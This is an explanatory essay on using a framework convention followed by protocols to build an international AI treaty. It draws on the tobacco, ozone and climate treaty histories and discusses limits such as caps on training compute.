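# Framework conventions and protocols as a staged design for an international AI treaty

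## What is a framework convention, and why do states start with one?

A framework convention is a binding treaty that sets objectives, general duties and institutions for an area of international concern and leaves most specific obligations to later instruments. These are usually protocols, which are separate treaties that bind only the states that ratify them. States have used this design mainly for environmental problems. The ozone convention of 1985 preceded the Montreal Protocol, and the climate and biodiversity conventions of 1992 preceded the Kyoto and Cartagena protocols. The World Health Organization (WHO) later followed these precedents for its tobacco treaty, according to a United Nations note on the treaty's history. Several authors now propose the same design for artificial intelligence, including the legal scholars Villalobos and Maas in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*.

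The drawback of staging is that the first treaty does not yet limit anything. Anyone proposing this design for AI therefore has to show that states will go on to adopt limits in time. Whether they will depends partly on how treaties acquire legal force.

### How a treaty comes to bind

Before negotiations can begin, they need a mandate. Governments decide which problem to address, which states take part and which forum hosts the talks. These choices shape the result, because a state can win concessions only on the issues and from the states that the negotiation includes (Gehring 2007, *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*). The Nordic countries spent about a decade taking the problem of cross-border air pollution from one organisation to another before they found a forum that included both Cold War blocs and North America. For tobacco, the WHO's governing assembly passed a first resolution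 in 1996, but a working group started on a text only in 1999 (Phelan and Pillai 2021, *International Health Law in Perspective*). Such a group normally prepares draft elements of the treaty and, if governments have chosen a framework convention, also suggests topics for the first protocols (Nikogosian, *Process for a Multilateral Treaty*).

States then negotiate the text. For tobacco, this took six sessions between October 2000 and February 2003, according to *World Health Organization's Framework Convention for Tobacco Control*, from the American Society of International Law (ASIL). In environmental talks, delegates work mostly by consensus, which means a decision is adopted unless a delegation raises an objection and presents it as an obstacle to the decision. No state has to vote yes, and a state that does not care about a passage counts as agreeing to it. Delegations put contested passages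 in brackets and remove the brackets once nobody objects.

Adoption then fixes the text. Meyer's *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance* (2014) stresses that adoption is collective and non-binding, but that no state can skip it, because individual governments have nothing to consent to until the conference has approved a text. The WHO assembly adopted the tobacco convention in May 2003.

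Governments then sign the treaty, often within a year. A signature expresses general support but does not yet oblige the state to carry the treaty out. That obligation requires ratification, the state's formal consent to accept the treaty as law, which in most legal systems takes an act of parliament. The treaty enters into force once a set number of states have ratified it. Until then, even states that have ratified do not have to carry it out. From that date they are parties, and states that ratify later join individually. The tobacco convention entered into force quickly, in February 2005.

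A protocol has to go through its own adoption, ratification and entry into force. The parties to the tobacco convention adopted their first protocol, on illicit trade, in 2012, and it entered into force in September 2018. By May 2021 the convention had 182 parties and the protocol had 62, so about 120 parties had accepted the convention's general duty to counter smuggling but not the protocol's detailed obligations.

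### What the first treaty contains

International law has no definition of a framework convention. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties dates from 1969, before the technique became established, and *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool* (Matz-Lück, 2009) finds no fixed model, only features that most examples share. *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?* (Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester, 2008) gives the fullest list of these features. A framework convention defines the area it covers, states an objective and sets out principles for later rule-making, such as precaution or special consideration for developing countries. It contains general duties, typically to take "appropriate measures" towards the objective. The duties on research, exchange of information and reporting can be quite elaborate; parties to the tobacco convention, for example, must report every two years. The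 convention also creates institutions and sets out how they make further rules. The main one is the conference of the parties (COP), which meets regularly to review the treaty and can launch or adopt further instruments. A secretariat does the administrative work.

A framework convention's general duties bind the parties from its entry into force, in Villalobos and Maas's phrase "in their vague form". Nikogosian lists the belief that such a treaty has no legal force until the first protocol arrives among the misconceptions about the design. The confusion arises because the duties are legally binding but not very precise. A party to the climate convention that never compiles an inventory of its emissions is plainly in breach, but one that compiles an inventory, adopts a weak national programme and still sees its emissions rise is much harder to fault. Abbott and colleagues, who favour the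 design, concede that the first treaty alone can do little to change behaviour in the short term.

For AI, this separation determines what counts as a binding limit, meaning a specific legal duty that restricts AI development or use. A duty to take appropriate measures against serious AI risks would be legally binding but too general to count, because an inspector would have little to check. A ceiling on training compute would count, because each party would have to stop anyone on its territory from training a model with more than a stated number of floating-point operations (FLOP). A ban on a type of system would also count. Villalobos and Maas collect several such proposals, including a prohibition of lethal autonomous weapons modelled on the bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, and moratoria on particular types of advanced AI. They also mention Daniel Dewey's older idea of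 a convention with strict safety rules for certain kinds of AI development, which would count to the extent that the rules were specific. A treaty whose first text already contains binding limits is a limits-first treaty.

### What can come after it

Parties can add to a framework convention in several ways, which differ in legal force. Protocols are the best known. The comparison below follows Gehring.

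| Instrument | How states make it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | The COP or a separate conference adopts it; each state then ratifies | Only the parties that ratify it, once enough have done so |
| Amendment | The COP usually adopts it, often by two-thirds or three-quarters; each party then ratifies | Only the parties that ratify it, once enough have done so |
| Change to an annex | The COP adopts it; no ratification | In the usual version, every party that does not object within a set period, often 90 days |
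| COP decision | The COP adopts it, normally by consensus; no ratification | Disputed in law; parties mostly follow it in practice |

Because states must ratify them, protocols and amendments are slow to take effect, and each may bind a different subset of the parties. In the early 1970s states tried to avoid these problems by putting general rules in the body of a treaty and the operative detail in an annex that the parties could change without ratification. The annex often held the most important provisions. Under CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, the parties use annexes to decide which species fall under the trade restrictions, which is a major decision for species such as elephants and whales. Some treaties also protect states from being bound by a change when a competitor is not. Under the 1946 whaling convention, if one member opts out of a change, the others get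 extra time to opt out too. Gehring suspects that states became wary of annexes because they were so powerful, and later conventions mostly limit the procedure to technical detail. The Montreal Protocol goes further than any of these treaties, since a qualified majority can tighten existing reduction targets even for parties that voted against the change. Gehring knew of no other environmental treaty that had copied this procedure.

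The legal status of COP decisions is less clear, and drafters tend to leave it that way. Wiersema argues in *The New International Law Makers?* (2009) that consensus decisions fit neither the accepted sources of international law nor the usual division between binding hard law and non-binding soft law, because both schemes are built around rules that can stand on their own. Such decisions can still change a regime substantially. Meyer gives the example of the Ramsar Convention on wetlands, whose parties moved, through a series of non-binding decisions, from protecting listed sites to the "wise use" of every wetland on their territory. According to Gehring, states comply because a government that breaks its word damages its reputation, may unravel a package deal that benefits it, and may lose privileges under the treaty.

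This method seems to have limits, however. In 1994 the COP of the Basel Convention on hazardous waste decided to ban exports of the waste from the rich OECD countries to the rest of the world. Some parties denied that a decision could change their obligations, so the COP adopted the ban again in 1995 as an amendment. Eleven years later, too few parties had ratified the amendment for it to enter into force. A costly prohibition therefore cannot safely rest on a COP decision alone, and a prohibition on a type of AI system would surely be costly to some parties.

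### The alternatives

States facing a new problem could instead negotiate one treaty that settles everything in detail. Gehring likens this to what economists call a complete contract, which tries to provide for every eventuality in advance. Its main advantage is that the critical obligations apply as soon as the treaty takes effect. Phelan and Pillai add that a single treaty lets states tackle the hard questions before the momentum created by a crisis fades. But detailed treaties can become outdated and turn into what lawyers call "sleeping treaties", such as the 1940 convention on nature protection in the Western Hemisphere, which created no institutions that could keep it up to date. Negotiations over a comprehensive treaty can also become unmanageable, as those on the law of the sea threatened to, and a state may refuse to join because of one article. When Phelan and Pillai wrote, the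 Ottawa treaty on anti-personnel mines had 164 parties, but 33 countries, including most permanent members of the Security Council, had not signed. Phelan and Pillai think the treaty still achieved a good deal. Limits on AI, however, might not work without countries of that size.

States could instead conclude a series of unconnected treaties, one per issue, which Matz-Lück and others call the "piecemeal" approach. Willing states can then move on each issue at their own speed, but the resulting system is fragmented, with no common COP or secretariat to coordinate the treaties. Gehring counts more than 200 separate environmental treaty systems and considers the separation arguably a strength, because combining problems on which every state must do much the same thing makes negotiations more complex without giving any state more to trade.

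In *Pathways to international cooperation*, a chapter first published in 2004, Abbott and Snidal ask how states move from one level or type of cooperation to another. Abbott and colleagues summarise three routes from the chapter, each of which starts with a weakness that states aim to repair later. A framework convention has many parties and legal force but little content. A soft-law declaration has many adherents and real content but is not binding. A plurilateral treaty is binding and has content, but only a few states join. On this view, the dispute over how to begin cooperating on AI is partly about which weakness is easiest to repair.

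Some framework conventions, called hybrid conventions, also contain specific obligations from the start. The Basel Convention, for example, regulated shipments of waste in detail but left liability for damage to a later protocol. Mediterranean states made ratification of the 1976 Barcelona Convention conditional on accepting two substantive protocols at the same time.

### The case for general commitments first

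Uncertainty is the most familiar reason for delay. States may not know whether a problem exists, how severe it is, when it will arrive, which remedies work or who would pay for them. Abbott and colleagues argue that governments in that position will not accept concrete commitments but may well agree to investigate. Gehring describes how such investigation can change the politics. Under the 1979 convention on long-range air pollution in Europe and North America, a monitoring programme calculated how much pollution each country imported and exported, and the parties later used it to allocate emission targets. Once a shared assessment has shown that a country exports its pollution, its delegates can no longer plead ignorance and must either give way or openly defend a selfish position.

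Limited obligations also bring in more states. A government that would refuse a specific limit can join the convention, take part in the meetings and decide later whether to join each protocol. *Protocols for the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, a 2000 article in the WHO's *Bulletin*, states the underlying premise that splitting the obligations into smaller, more manageable pieces advances the overall goal.

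A more ambitious claim is that states learn to want the limits. Abbott and colleagues distinguish cognitive consensus, a shared view of the facts, from normative consensus, a shared view of what states ought to do about them. They take this distinction from a briefing paper on the approach that Daniel Bodansky wrote for the tobacco negotiations in 1999. Regular meetings are supposed to build both kinds of consensus, along with trust. For the strongest version of the claim, Abbott and colleagues cite the environmental law scholars Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope. On this version, states that go straight to a demanding treaty may commit themselves only superficially or insincerely. This is the hardest part of the case to check because sincerity is difficult to observe. Whether shallow treaties deepen with time is also a contested empirical question.

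A framework convention also reduces the bargaining needed later. Once a COP, a secretariat and a set of principles exist, negotiators do not have to create them again, so a protocol can be short. Meyer gives the example of the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants. When its COP adds a chemical to the list, the convention's existing rules apply to it, whereas states acting outside the convention would have to renegotiate those rules.

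Meyer's own argument is that a lasting seat in negotiations gives states influence over later agreements. Suppose a developing country gives way on intellectual property this year because the United States has promised to give way on farm subsidies next year. If the two subjects belong to separate treaties, the developing country has no formal way to hold the United States to its promise. If both belong to a standing body that works by consensus, it can block the later agreement until the promise is kept. A seat also lets a state keep its say if its power declines, which protects both states already in decline and rising states whose gains might reverse. Meyer argues that both will therefore concede more today than they otherwise would.

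But under a consensus rule, a guaranteed seat also gives each state a veto, as Meyer acknowledges. Members of a COP cannot drop a holdout and proceed, as willing states can in looser negotiations. When the members of the International Criminal Court negotiated amendments on the crime of aggression at Kampala in 2010, they needed everyone's consent. States that favoured weaker amendments extracted concessions, although some probably never meant to ratify them. A single dispute could therefore wipe out the savings that Abbott and colleagues expect from ready-made institutions. Meyer says that majority voting and non-binding decisions offer ways around a holdout, but procedures that formally bind dissenters remain rare.

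### The stalemate objection

In three cases in Gehring's history, states settled for a framework because they could not agree on limits, whereas most of the reasoning above assumes that they choose one because they do not yet know enough or trust each other enough. The air pollution convention of 1979 reflected continuing disagreement about cuts in emissions. In 1985 states could not agree on hard obligations to protect the ozone layer, and in 1992 they could not agree on a clause committing them to stabilise carbon dioxide emissions.

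One objection is that if choosing a framework is already a sign of stalemate, the protocol should be hard to negotiate too, because much the same states will bring much the same interests to it. Matz-Lück notes that framework conventions and protocols, despite their benefits, are still subject to the ordinary law and practice of treaties, so they are not in themselves easier to negotiate or more flexible than other agreements. Phelan and Pillai warn that rushing to a high-level consensus can use up the available political will on a text without detailed duties. Negotiation is also expensive, and they cite an anecdotal figure of a million dollars a day for the last week of talks on the tobacco convention.

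Defenders can reply that the first treaty changes the conditions under which states bargain. Reluctant governments now have to report, answer other parties' demands at every meeting and face assessments they helped to commission. The defenders' best example is the air pollution convention, which began in open disagreement but by 2007 had eight protocols in force, covering virtually all the important air pollutants. An early stalemate therefore need not last, though domestic opinion or cheaper technology, rather than the convention, might have ended this one.

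They can also say that the realistic alternative was no treaty at all. This is persuasive where negotiators tried and failed to agree on limits, but much less so where they chose a framework without trying. States can shorten the delay by negotiating protocols in parallel with the convention, as Phelan and Pillai recommend, or by starting on them before the convention enters into force, which Gehring reports is common practice. Parallel talks do not resolve the disagreement, however.

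Whether a framework convention leads to a protocol therefore depends largely on why the states disagree. A government that opposes a ceiling on training compute because it doubts the danger may change its mind after some years of shared assessments. But one that accepts the danger and still wants to lead in AI has no such reason to change, and under a consensus rule it can block the protocol.

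## How did the ozone treaties reach binding limits within three years?

The ozone treaties look like the best evidence that a stalemate over limits need not last. In March 1985 governments could not agree to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, so they settled for a framework convention. In September 1987 they adopted a protocol that would halve production of the main CFCs. The strength of this precedent for a staged AI treaty depends on whether the convention brought about the change.

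### From Vienna to Montreal

The warning about CFCs was more than ten years old when countries adopted the ozone framework convention in 1985. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from these gases destroys the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation. In the late 1970s the United States, Canada and some Nordic countries restricted CFC spray cans, and in 1980 the European Community capped its CFC production capacity. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) then set up a working group, which drafted the convention and worked on a CFC protocol alongside it.

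The group finished only the convention. In *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), Richard Benedick, who later led the US delegation, writes that the talks deadlocked because each side wanted the other to adopt what it had already done at home. The United States and its allies asked for a ban on most spray cans. The Community asked for a cap on production capacity, which would have cost its own producers little because they had capacity to spare.

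Thirty-six states adopted the convention in Vienna on 22 March 1985. It obliges parties to take "appropriate measures", but to control activities only if they find that these damage the ozone layer or are likely to. CFCs appear only in an annex, in a list of substances that might affect ozone, together with carbon dioxide, methane and water. The conference also adopted a resolution on the unfinished protocol, which is in the final act reproduced in UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985). In it, the conference asked UNEP to reconvene the negotiators, called for a workshop on the costs and effects of controls, and authorised another conference to adopt a protocol "if possible in 1987". Japan put on record that governments should wait for a scientific review before deciding whether to continue work on the protocol.

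Two months before the final conference, delegations had still not agreed which chemicals the protocol would cover. The July 1987 draft, UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol on [Chlorofluorocarbons] [and Other Ozone-Depleting Substances]* (1987), still had them in brackets in its title. The United States had asked for eventual cuts of up to 95%, while the Community had opened with a freeze. They compromised on a 50% cut, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, after a three-day conference of 55 states and the Community.

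The Protocol could take effect only after at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it. Together, they had to account for two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986, according to UNEP's *Article 16*. The Vienna Convention, which needed twenty ratifications, also had to enter into force first. It did so on 22 September 1988, according to the American Society of International Law's reprint *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). The Protocol followed on 1 January 1989, and its first limit applied from July of that year.

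The "three years" are therefore the time between the adoption of the Vienna Convention and the adoption of the Montreal Protocol. The first limit took effect more than four years after the Vienna conference. UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* (1992) records a warning from Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, that the world would continue to bear the consequences for decades because governments had taken 14 years, from 1973 to 1987, to agree on a protocol for a known problem.

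### The first limits and how parties tightened them

UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) originally covered five CFCs and three halons, which are used to fight fires. It limited each party's production and consumption, defining consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Parties multiplied the tonnage of each chemical by an estimate of its power to destroy ozone, from 0.6 for the mildest CFC to 10 for the most damaging halon, then added up the results separately for CFCs and halons. The limits applied to these totals, so a country could choose which CFCs to give up first.

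The Montreal Protocol included several concessions. Producers could exceed their limits by 10 to 15% to supply developing countries or to consolidate factories. A state could also count the output of certain plants already under construction toward its baseline, which suited the Soviet Union's five-year plan. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply as long as their annual use stayed below 0.3 kilograms per person. Two-thirds of the parties could also vote to cancel the 50% cut, if they represented two-thirds of consumption.

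Instead, the parties deepened the cuts in London in 1990 and in Copenhagen in 1992. All percentages below are shares of a party's 1986 level.

| Agreed at | Five main CFCs | Halons |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from July 1989, 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 | 100% from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 | 50% from 1995, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 | zero from 1994 |

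These dates apply to industrialised countries, and the later schedules allow some exceptions, such as for essential uses. According to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* (1990), the London meeting dropped the 20% cut due in 1993 in exchange for the much larger cuts that followed.

Parties made all the changes in the table through the adjustment procedure. They have had to review the controls in 1990 and at least every four years since, with help from expert panels on science, technology and economics. Based on these reviews, they can change the limits for any chemical already on the list. The secretariat circulates a proposal six months before the meeting, and the parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change. Under the 1987 rule, that majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption.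 The new limit binds all parties six months after formal notice, without ratification. A party that cannot accept the result can leave, but only after four years, and its withdrawal takes another year to become effective.

The consumption test gave the biggest users the most weight. In London, the parties agreed to replace it with a requirement for separate majorities among developing countries and among all other parties, so either group can now block an adjustment.

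The London meeting used both the adjustment procedure and the ordinary method of amendment, which shows how much time adjustment saves. The adjustments entered into force on 7 March 1991, just over eight months after the meeting, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1991). The meeting also adopted the London Amendment, which extended controls to carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and further CFCs. States had to ratify the amendment, and it missed its planned date because too few did so in time.

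New chemicals always need an amendment of this kind. At Copenhagen the parties added hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry was using as a milder replacement for CFCs, and the pesticide methyl bromide, according to the Global Atmosphere Division's *Summary of Revisions to the Montreal Protocol* (1993). The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), another group of replacements, which do not deplete ozone but do warm the climate. Richer countries must cut HFCs by 85% by 2036, and developing countries by 80 or 85% about a decade later. A 2026 briefing from UNEP projects that this will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. In August 2026 Madagascar became the 174th country to ratify, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026).

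The ozone layer is slowly recovering. According to the 2022 scientific assessment by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and UNEP, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if states keep to their current policies. The 1987 limits alone would not have achieved this. Robert Watson, who chaired the assessment panels, told the Copenhagen meeting that even if every country applied the stricter London limits, chlorine in the atmosphere would rise from about 3.5 to over 4 parts per billion by around 2000. The recovery is therefore mostly due to the later tightening of the limits, and the speed of the first agreement does not explain that tightening.

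### Why agreement came in 1987

Only something that changed after March 1985 can explain the speed, which rules out several familiar explanations. A few companies, with DuPont the largest, made most of the world's CFCs, and this surely made a deal easier to negotiate. But that was already true in 1985, when the talks failed to produce binding limits.

The discovery of the ozone hole fits the dates better. In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Benedick nevertheless denies that the finding shaped the negotiations. Scientists had not yet established what caused the hole, so delegates argued from models of slow global depletion. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), a later history of the regime, Edward Parson also attributes a small role to the hole before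 Montreal. He attributes a larger one to the international scientific assessment that WMO and others completed at about this time, because its authority made it harder for each side to rely on whichever studies suited it. Both accounts concern what persuaded negotiators, so news of the hole may still have made ministers at home readier to approve a deal. The hole's influence on the later cuts is much clearer, since firm evidence that CFCs had caused it arrived only after the Montreal conference.

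The position of the United States also changed, under pressure from domestic law. The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate CFCs if it expected them to endanger health through the ozone layer. An environmental group had sued the agency for failing to act, and under the settlement the EPA had to decide on further regulation in 1987. American producers therefore faced possible limits that their European competitors would escape. In September 1986 their main lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, endorsed international limits on growth, and DuPont soon did the same. This domestic pressure is probably the best single explanation of the timing, because it accounts for both the change of position by the government that pressed hardest for cuts and the lack of united opposition from its industry.

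The US government also had less to lose than governments usually do in such talks. Scott Barrett points out in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that, on the EPA's estimates, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country cut them. By those estimates, preventing skin cancers at home was worth far more than the cuts would cost. American negotiators could therefore credibly threaten to act alone.

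Governments agreed to the 1987 limits before refrigeration and electronics had good substitutes, though spray cans already had other propellants. DuPont had estimated in 1986 that it could offer some substitutes in about five years if there was a market for them, and the Montreal conference asked for a workshop to identify where more research was needed. Because the limits required only a halving over ten years, governments needed only some confidence that substitutes would come. By November 1992, the phase-out was running about three years ahead of the London schedule, at much lower cost than experts had estimated in 1989. Much of the technology came after the limits, and partly because of them. Parson gives much of the credit to the Protocol's technical panels, on which engineers from the industries concerned worked out which uses could change and how soon.

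Trade restrictions dealt with the fear that production would move to countries outside the treaty. Within a year of the Protocol's entry into force, parties had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties, and they were to list products containing those chemicals for a further ban. From 1993 a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when it calculated its consumption. A non-party that could show it obeyed the limits was exempt. The London Amendment extended the pressure to later rounds by treating any state that had not accepted the controls on a chemical as a non-party for that chemical. Barrett considers these restrictions central because, together with the two-thirds threshold, they made joining worthwhile once enough other countries had joined. The restrictions cannot explain why governments returned to the table in 1986, since they were part of the deal that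 followed. They probably help explain why producers' governments accepted cuts and why membership spread, though the evidence is indirect. The Community, for example, promised prompt ratification at the Montreal conference, before anyone had applied a ban.

The parties did not agree on the Multilateral Fund until 1990. In UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), they committed to pay the agreed extra costs of compliance in developing countries and acknowledged that those countries' ability to comply would depend on the money and technology they received. The Fund therefore does not explain the speed of the 1987 agreement, but it matters for how many states joined. India had attended the Montreal conference as an observer and China as a participant, and both attended the Copenhagen meeting as parties. By then the Fund had approved 60 projects to phase out more than 30,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances,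 a fifth of consumption in the developing countries that had joined, although many contributors were behind with their payments.

### How much did the Vienna Convention contribute?

The Convention's institutions contributed nothing to the adoption of the Protocol, because they did not exist yet. The Convention entered into force a year after the Montreal conference, so its COP had never met and no party had a duty to report or do research. Tolba called the conference under a decision that UNEP's Governing Council made in May 1985. Abbott and others argue for the framework approach on the grounds that governments learn to want limits by meeting as parties, but that idea cannot explain this case. The Convention was even a small obstacle, since the Protocol could not enter into force without it. At Montreal, Denmark had to promise on the Community's behalf that all its members would ratify the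 Convention in time.

The Vienna conference did help, because its resolution set a target date for a protocol and called for a workshop. Benedick gives the informal workshops of 1986 much credit for loosening positions that had been fixed since the spray-can dispute, so learning did take place, but outside the treaty. The Convention's text also saved some drafting, because the Protocol uses the Convention's secretariat and its rules on amendments, annexes and withdrawal, and the Protocol's preamble refers to the parties' existing duty to protect the ozone layer. The Convention also brought some doubters into the process. Abbott and colleagues quote an observation that states still unconvinced of the need for action went along with it anyway.

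A protocol, or a single treaty with the same limits, would probably have come without the Convention. Work on CFC limits had begun before 1985, and the EPA's deadline did not depend on anything signed in Vienna. UNEP could simply have decided to continue the talks, as in effect it did. However, a conference that ended without a treaty would have looked like a failure, and governments that shared Japan's wish to wait might have prevailed for a few more years. This cannot be tested, but the ozone case is fairly weak evidence that a framework convention produces limits, and much better evidence that a protocol with an adjustment procedure can turn modest limits into strict ones.

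Some of these conditions hold for frontier AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the United States first in development and China about seven months behind, so a few governments could cover most of it. Training compute can be counted, as CFCs could, but it is a looser measure of harm. Finke notes that better data and algorithms would continue to improve models under a fixed ceiling, whereas a tonne of a given CFC does the same damage whoever makes it. The lack of substitutes is a bigger problem. Chemical companies could sell a different refrigerant that did the same job, but a developer that has to stay under a ceiling has no equivalent product to offer. The United States would have gained by limiting CFCs alone, but a country leading in AI might not gain by limiting itself, because a rival could use the time to catch up. Finke expects that members of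 an agreement might want to leave if an outsider came close to overtaking them. Negotiators could add trade restrictions and a fund. Winning over industry is harder, since American CFC producers came to prefer a treaty only when they expected stricter rules at home without one.

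## Why did the climate treaties take so much longer, and what do they bind states to do?

Governments used the same two-step design for climate change, but took far longer to impose limits. They adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in May 1992, and no country had to keep its emissions below a set figure until January 2008. In 2015 they adopted the Paris Agreement, which replaced binding limits with targets that each country chooses for itself and has no legal duty to meet. The ozone parties, by contrast, started with weak limits and made them strict.

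| Stage | Adopted | In force | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNFCCC | May 1992 | March 1994 | All parties report their emissions; industrialised countries also adopt policies to limit them, with a non-binding aim of returning to 1990 levels |
| Berlin Mandate | April 1995 | COP decision, no ratification | None on emissions; parties agree to negotiate limits for industrialised countries by 1997 |
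| Kyoto Protocol | December 1997 | February 2005 | Industrialised parties keep their emissions for 2008–2012 within fixed national totals |
| Copenhagen Accord | Not adopted (December 2009) | Never | None; states list voluntary targets |
| Durban mandate | December 2011 | COP decision, no ratification | None on emissions; parties agree to negotiate an agreement covering all of them by 2015 |
| Doha Amendment | December 2012 | 31 December 2020 | Industrialised parties that accept it keep to new totals for 2013–2020 |
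| Paris Agreement | December 2015 | November 2016 | All parties submit a national target every five years and take measures towards it |

### From an aim to a limit

The UN General Assembly wanted a climate treaty ready for the Rio summit of June 1992, which left negotiators 18 months, as Abbott and colleagues note. The convention (United Nations, 1992) obliges industrialised countries to adopt policies that limit their emissions and to report on them in detail, but it does not oblige them to reach a specific level or meet a deadline. In one paragraph the parties recognise that a return to "earlier levels" by the end of the decade would help. The next paragraph mentions 1990 levels, but only as the aim of the policies that countries report, and it gives no date.

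Governments could therefore interpret the text as they liked. When it signed, the European Community reaffirmed its aim of stabilising its carbon dioxide emissions at 1990 levels by 2000, according to the European Communities' *Council Decision of 15 December 1993* (1994). The United States had opposed a binding target. Its emissions in 2000 were more than 10% above the 1990 level, but this broke no legal duty.

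The convention entered into force on 21 March 1994, ninety days after the fiftieth ratification, and the COP had to hold its first session within a year. The convention required that session to review whether the duties of industrialised countries were adequate. The parties met in Berlin in spring 1995 and concluded that the duties were inadequate. The Berlin Mandate launched talks on numerical limits for these countries, which are listed in an annex to the convention, and ruled out new commitments for other parties.

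The result was the Kyoto Protocol of 11 December 1997, which gave each industrialised party an "assigned amount" of emissions for the five years from 2008 to 2012 (United Nations, 1997). This amount was the party's 1990 emissions multiplied by a percentage written into the Protocol, then by five. At Japan's 94%, for example, a country that emitted 1,000 million tonnes in 1990 could emit 4,700 million tonnes over the five years. The percentage was 92% for the European Community, 93% for the United States, 100% for Russia and 110% for Iceland. Together the limits were meant to bring the group's emissions at least 5% below 1990 levels.

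A party that expected to exceed its amount could buy part of another party's, or pay for projects that cut emissions elsewhere. A party that emitted less than its amount could carry the remainder into the next period. Expert teams reviewed each country's figures, so an outsider could tell whether a government had complied. Punishing a government that had not complied was harder, because any compliance procedure with binding consequences required an amendment to the Protocol, and the parties never adopted one.

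### Why Kyoto took seven years to enter into force

The Kyoto Protocol could enter into force only after at least 55 parties to the convention had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The requirement for 55 parties was easy to meet, and Iceland's ratification fulfilled it in May 2002. The emissions requirement assured governments that they would not have to cut emissions while most of their competitors did nothing.

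The United States accounted for about 36% of the relevant emissions. Its Senate had objected in advance to a treaty without commitments for developing countries, President Clinton never submitted the Protocol for approval, and in 2001 President Bush rejected it. The other industrialised countries accounted for about 64%, including Russia's 17%. Without Russia they could reach at most 47%, which was too little for the Protocol to enter into force. By 2004 the countries that had ratified accounted for 44%, and Russia's ratification that November raised the total to 62%. The Protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005.

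The Protocol's fate depended on Russia, and Russia made use of this position. In 2001 negotiators roughly doubled the credit it could claim for its forests. In May 2004 the European Union settled its terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised on the same day to speed up ratification. The Protocol's emissions limit barely constrained Russia, because its emissions had collapsed along with the Soviet economy and were far below the 1990 level.

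The Montreal Protocol's threshold was also weighted by size, but it caused no such trouble because the largest consumer wanted the treaty. A weighted threshold is therefore risky unless the biggest states support the treaty. If a protocol on AI could take effect only once it covered most of the world's computing capacity, the United States could probably block it alone.

### From Kyoto to Paris

Kyoto's limits covered only the years to 2012. The parties had to start considering the next set at least seven years before that, and did so in 2005. Unlike the ozone parties, they could not tighten limits by vote. New limits required an amendment, which three-quarters of the parties had to accept, and no country's limit could change without its written consent.

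The Kyoto parties adopted the Doha Amendment on 8 December 2012, three weeks before the first limits ran out. It set new limits for 2013 to 2020, with an overall cut of 18% below 1990 levels. Canada had already announced its withdrawal from Kyoto, and Japan and Russia declined to take on new limits. The countries that accepted them accounted for only about 15% of world emissions. The amendment needed 144 acceptances, most of them from developing countries that had no limits under it and therefore little reason to hurry. It entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it regulated. The delay did less practical damage than these dates suggest, because the EU, by far the largest member of the group with new limits, had been applying its target under its own law since 2013.

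Governments were also negotiating a broader agreement, which they had meant to conclude at Copenhagen in December 2009. There, a group of leaders, including those of the United States and China, settled on a short political text instead. The convention allowed the COP to set majorities for its decisions, but the parties had never agreed on a voting rule, so they needed consensus. A handful of states, including Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela, objected, and the COP only "took note" of the text, the Copenhagen Accord, rather than adopting it. The accord invited countries to list whatever targets they chose. Many did, including China and India, and this became the model for the Paris Agreement.

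At Durban in 2011 the parties agreed to negotiate "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force". This wording postponed the argument over how binding the result should be. More importantly, the new agreement would apply to all parties, which ended the exemption developing countries had secured in Berlin.

Governments adopted the United Nations' *Paris Agreement* on 12 December 2015. Under Article 4, each party must prepare, communicate and maintain a national target "that it intends to achieve", and must pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving it. Parties must submit a new target every five years, and each target is expected to go further than the last. They must also report on their progress, and every five years they jointly take stock of the overall effort.

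These duties are binding, but they concern what governments prepare, attempt and report. A country that submits a target and makes a serious attempt to reach it has complied, even if its emissions exceed the target. The International Court of Justice advised in 2025 that parties have less freedom in choosing their targets than many had assumed, but the agreement still does not set a numerical target for any country.

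The Paris Agreement also had a double threshold of 55 parties and 55% of emissions, this time counted worldwide. Meeting it took less than eleven months. China and the United States both joined in September 2016, and the agreement entered into force on 4 November.

### A retreat, or the price of membership?

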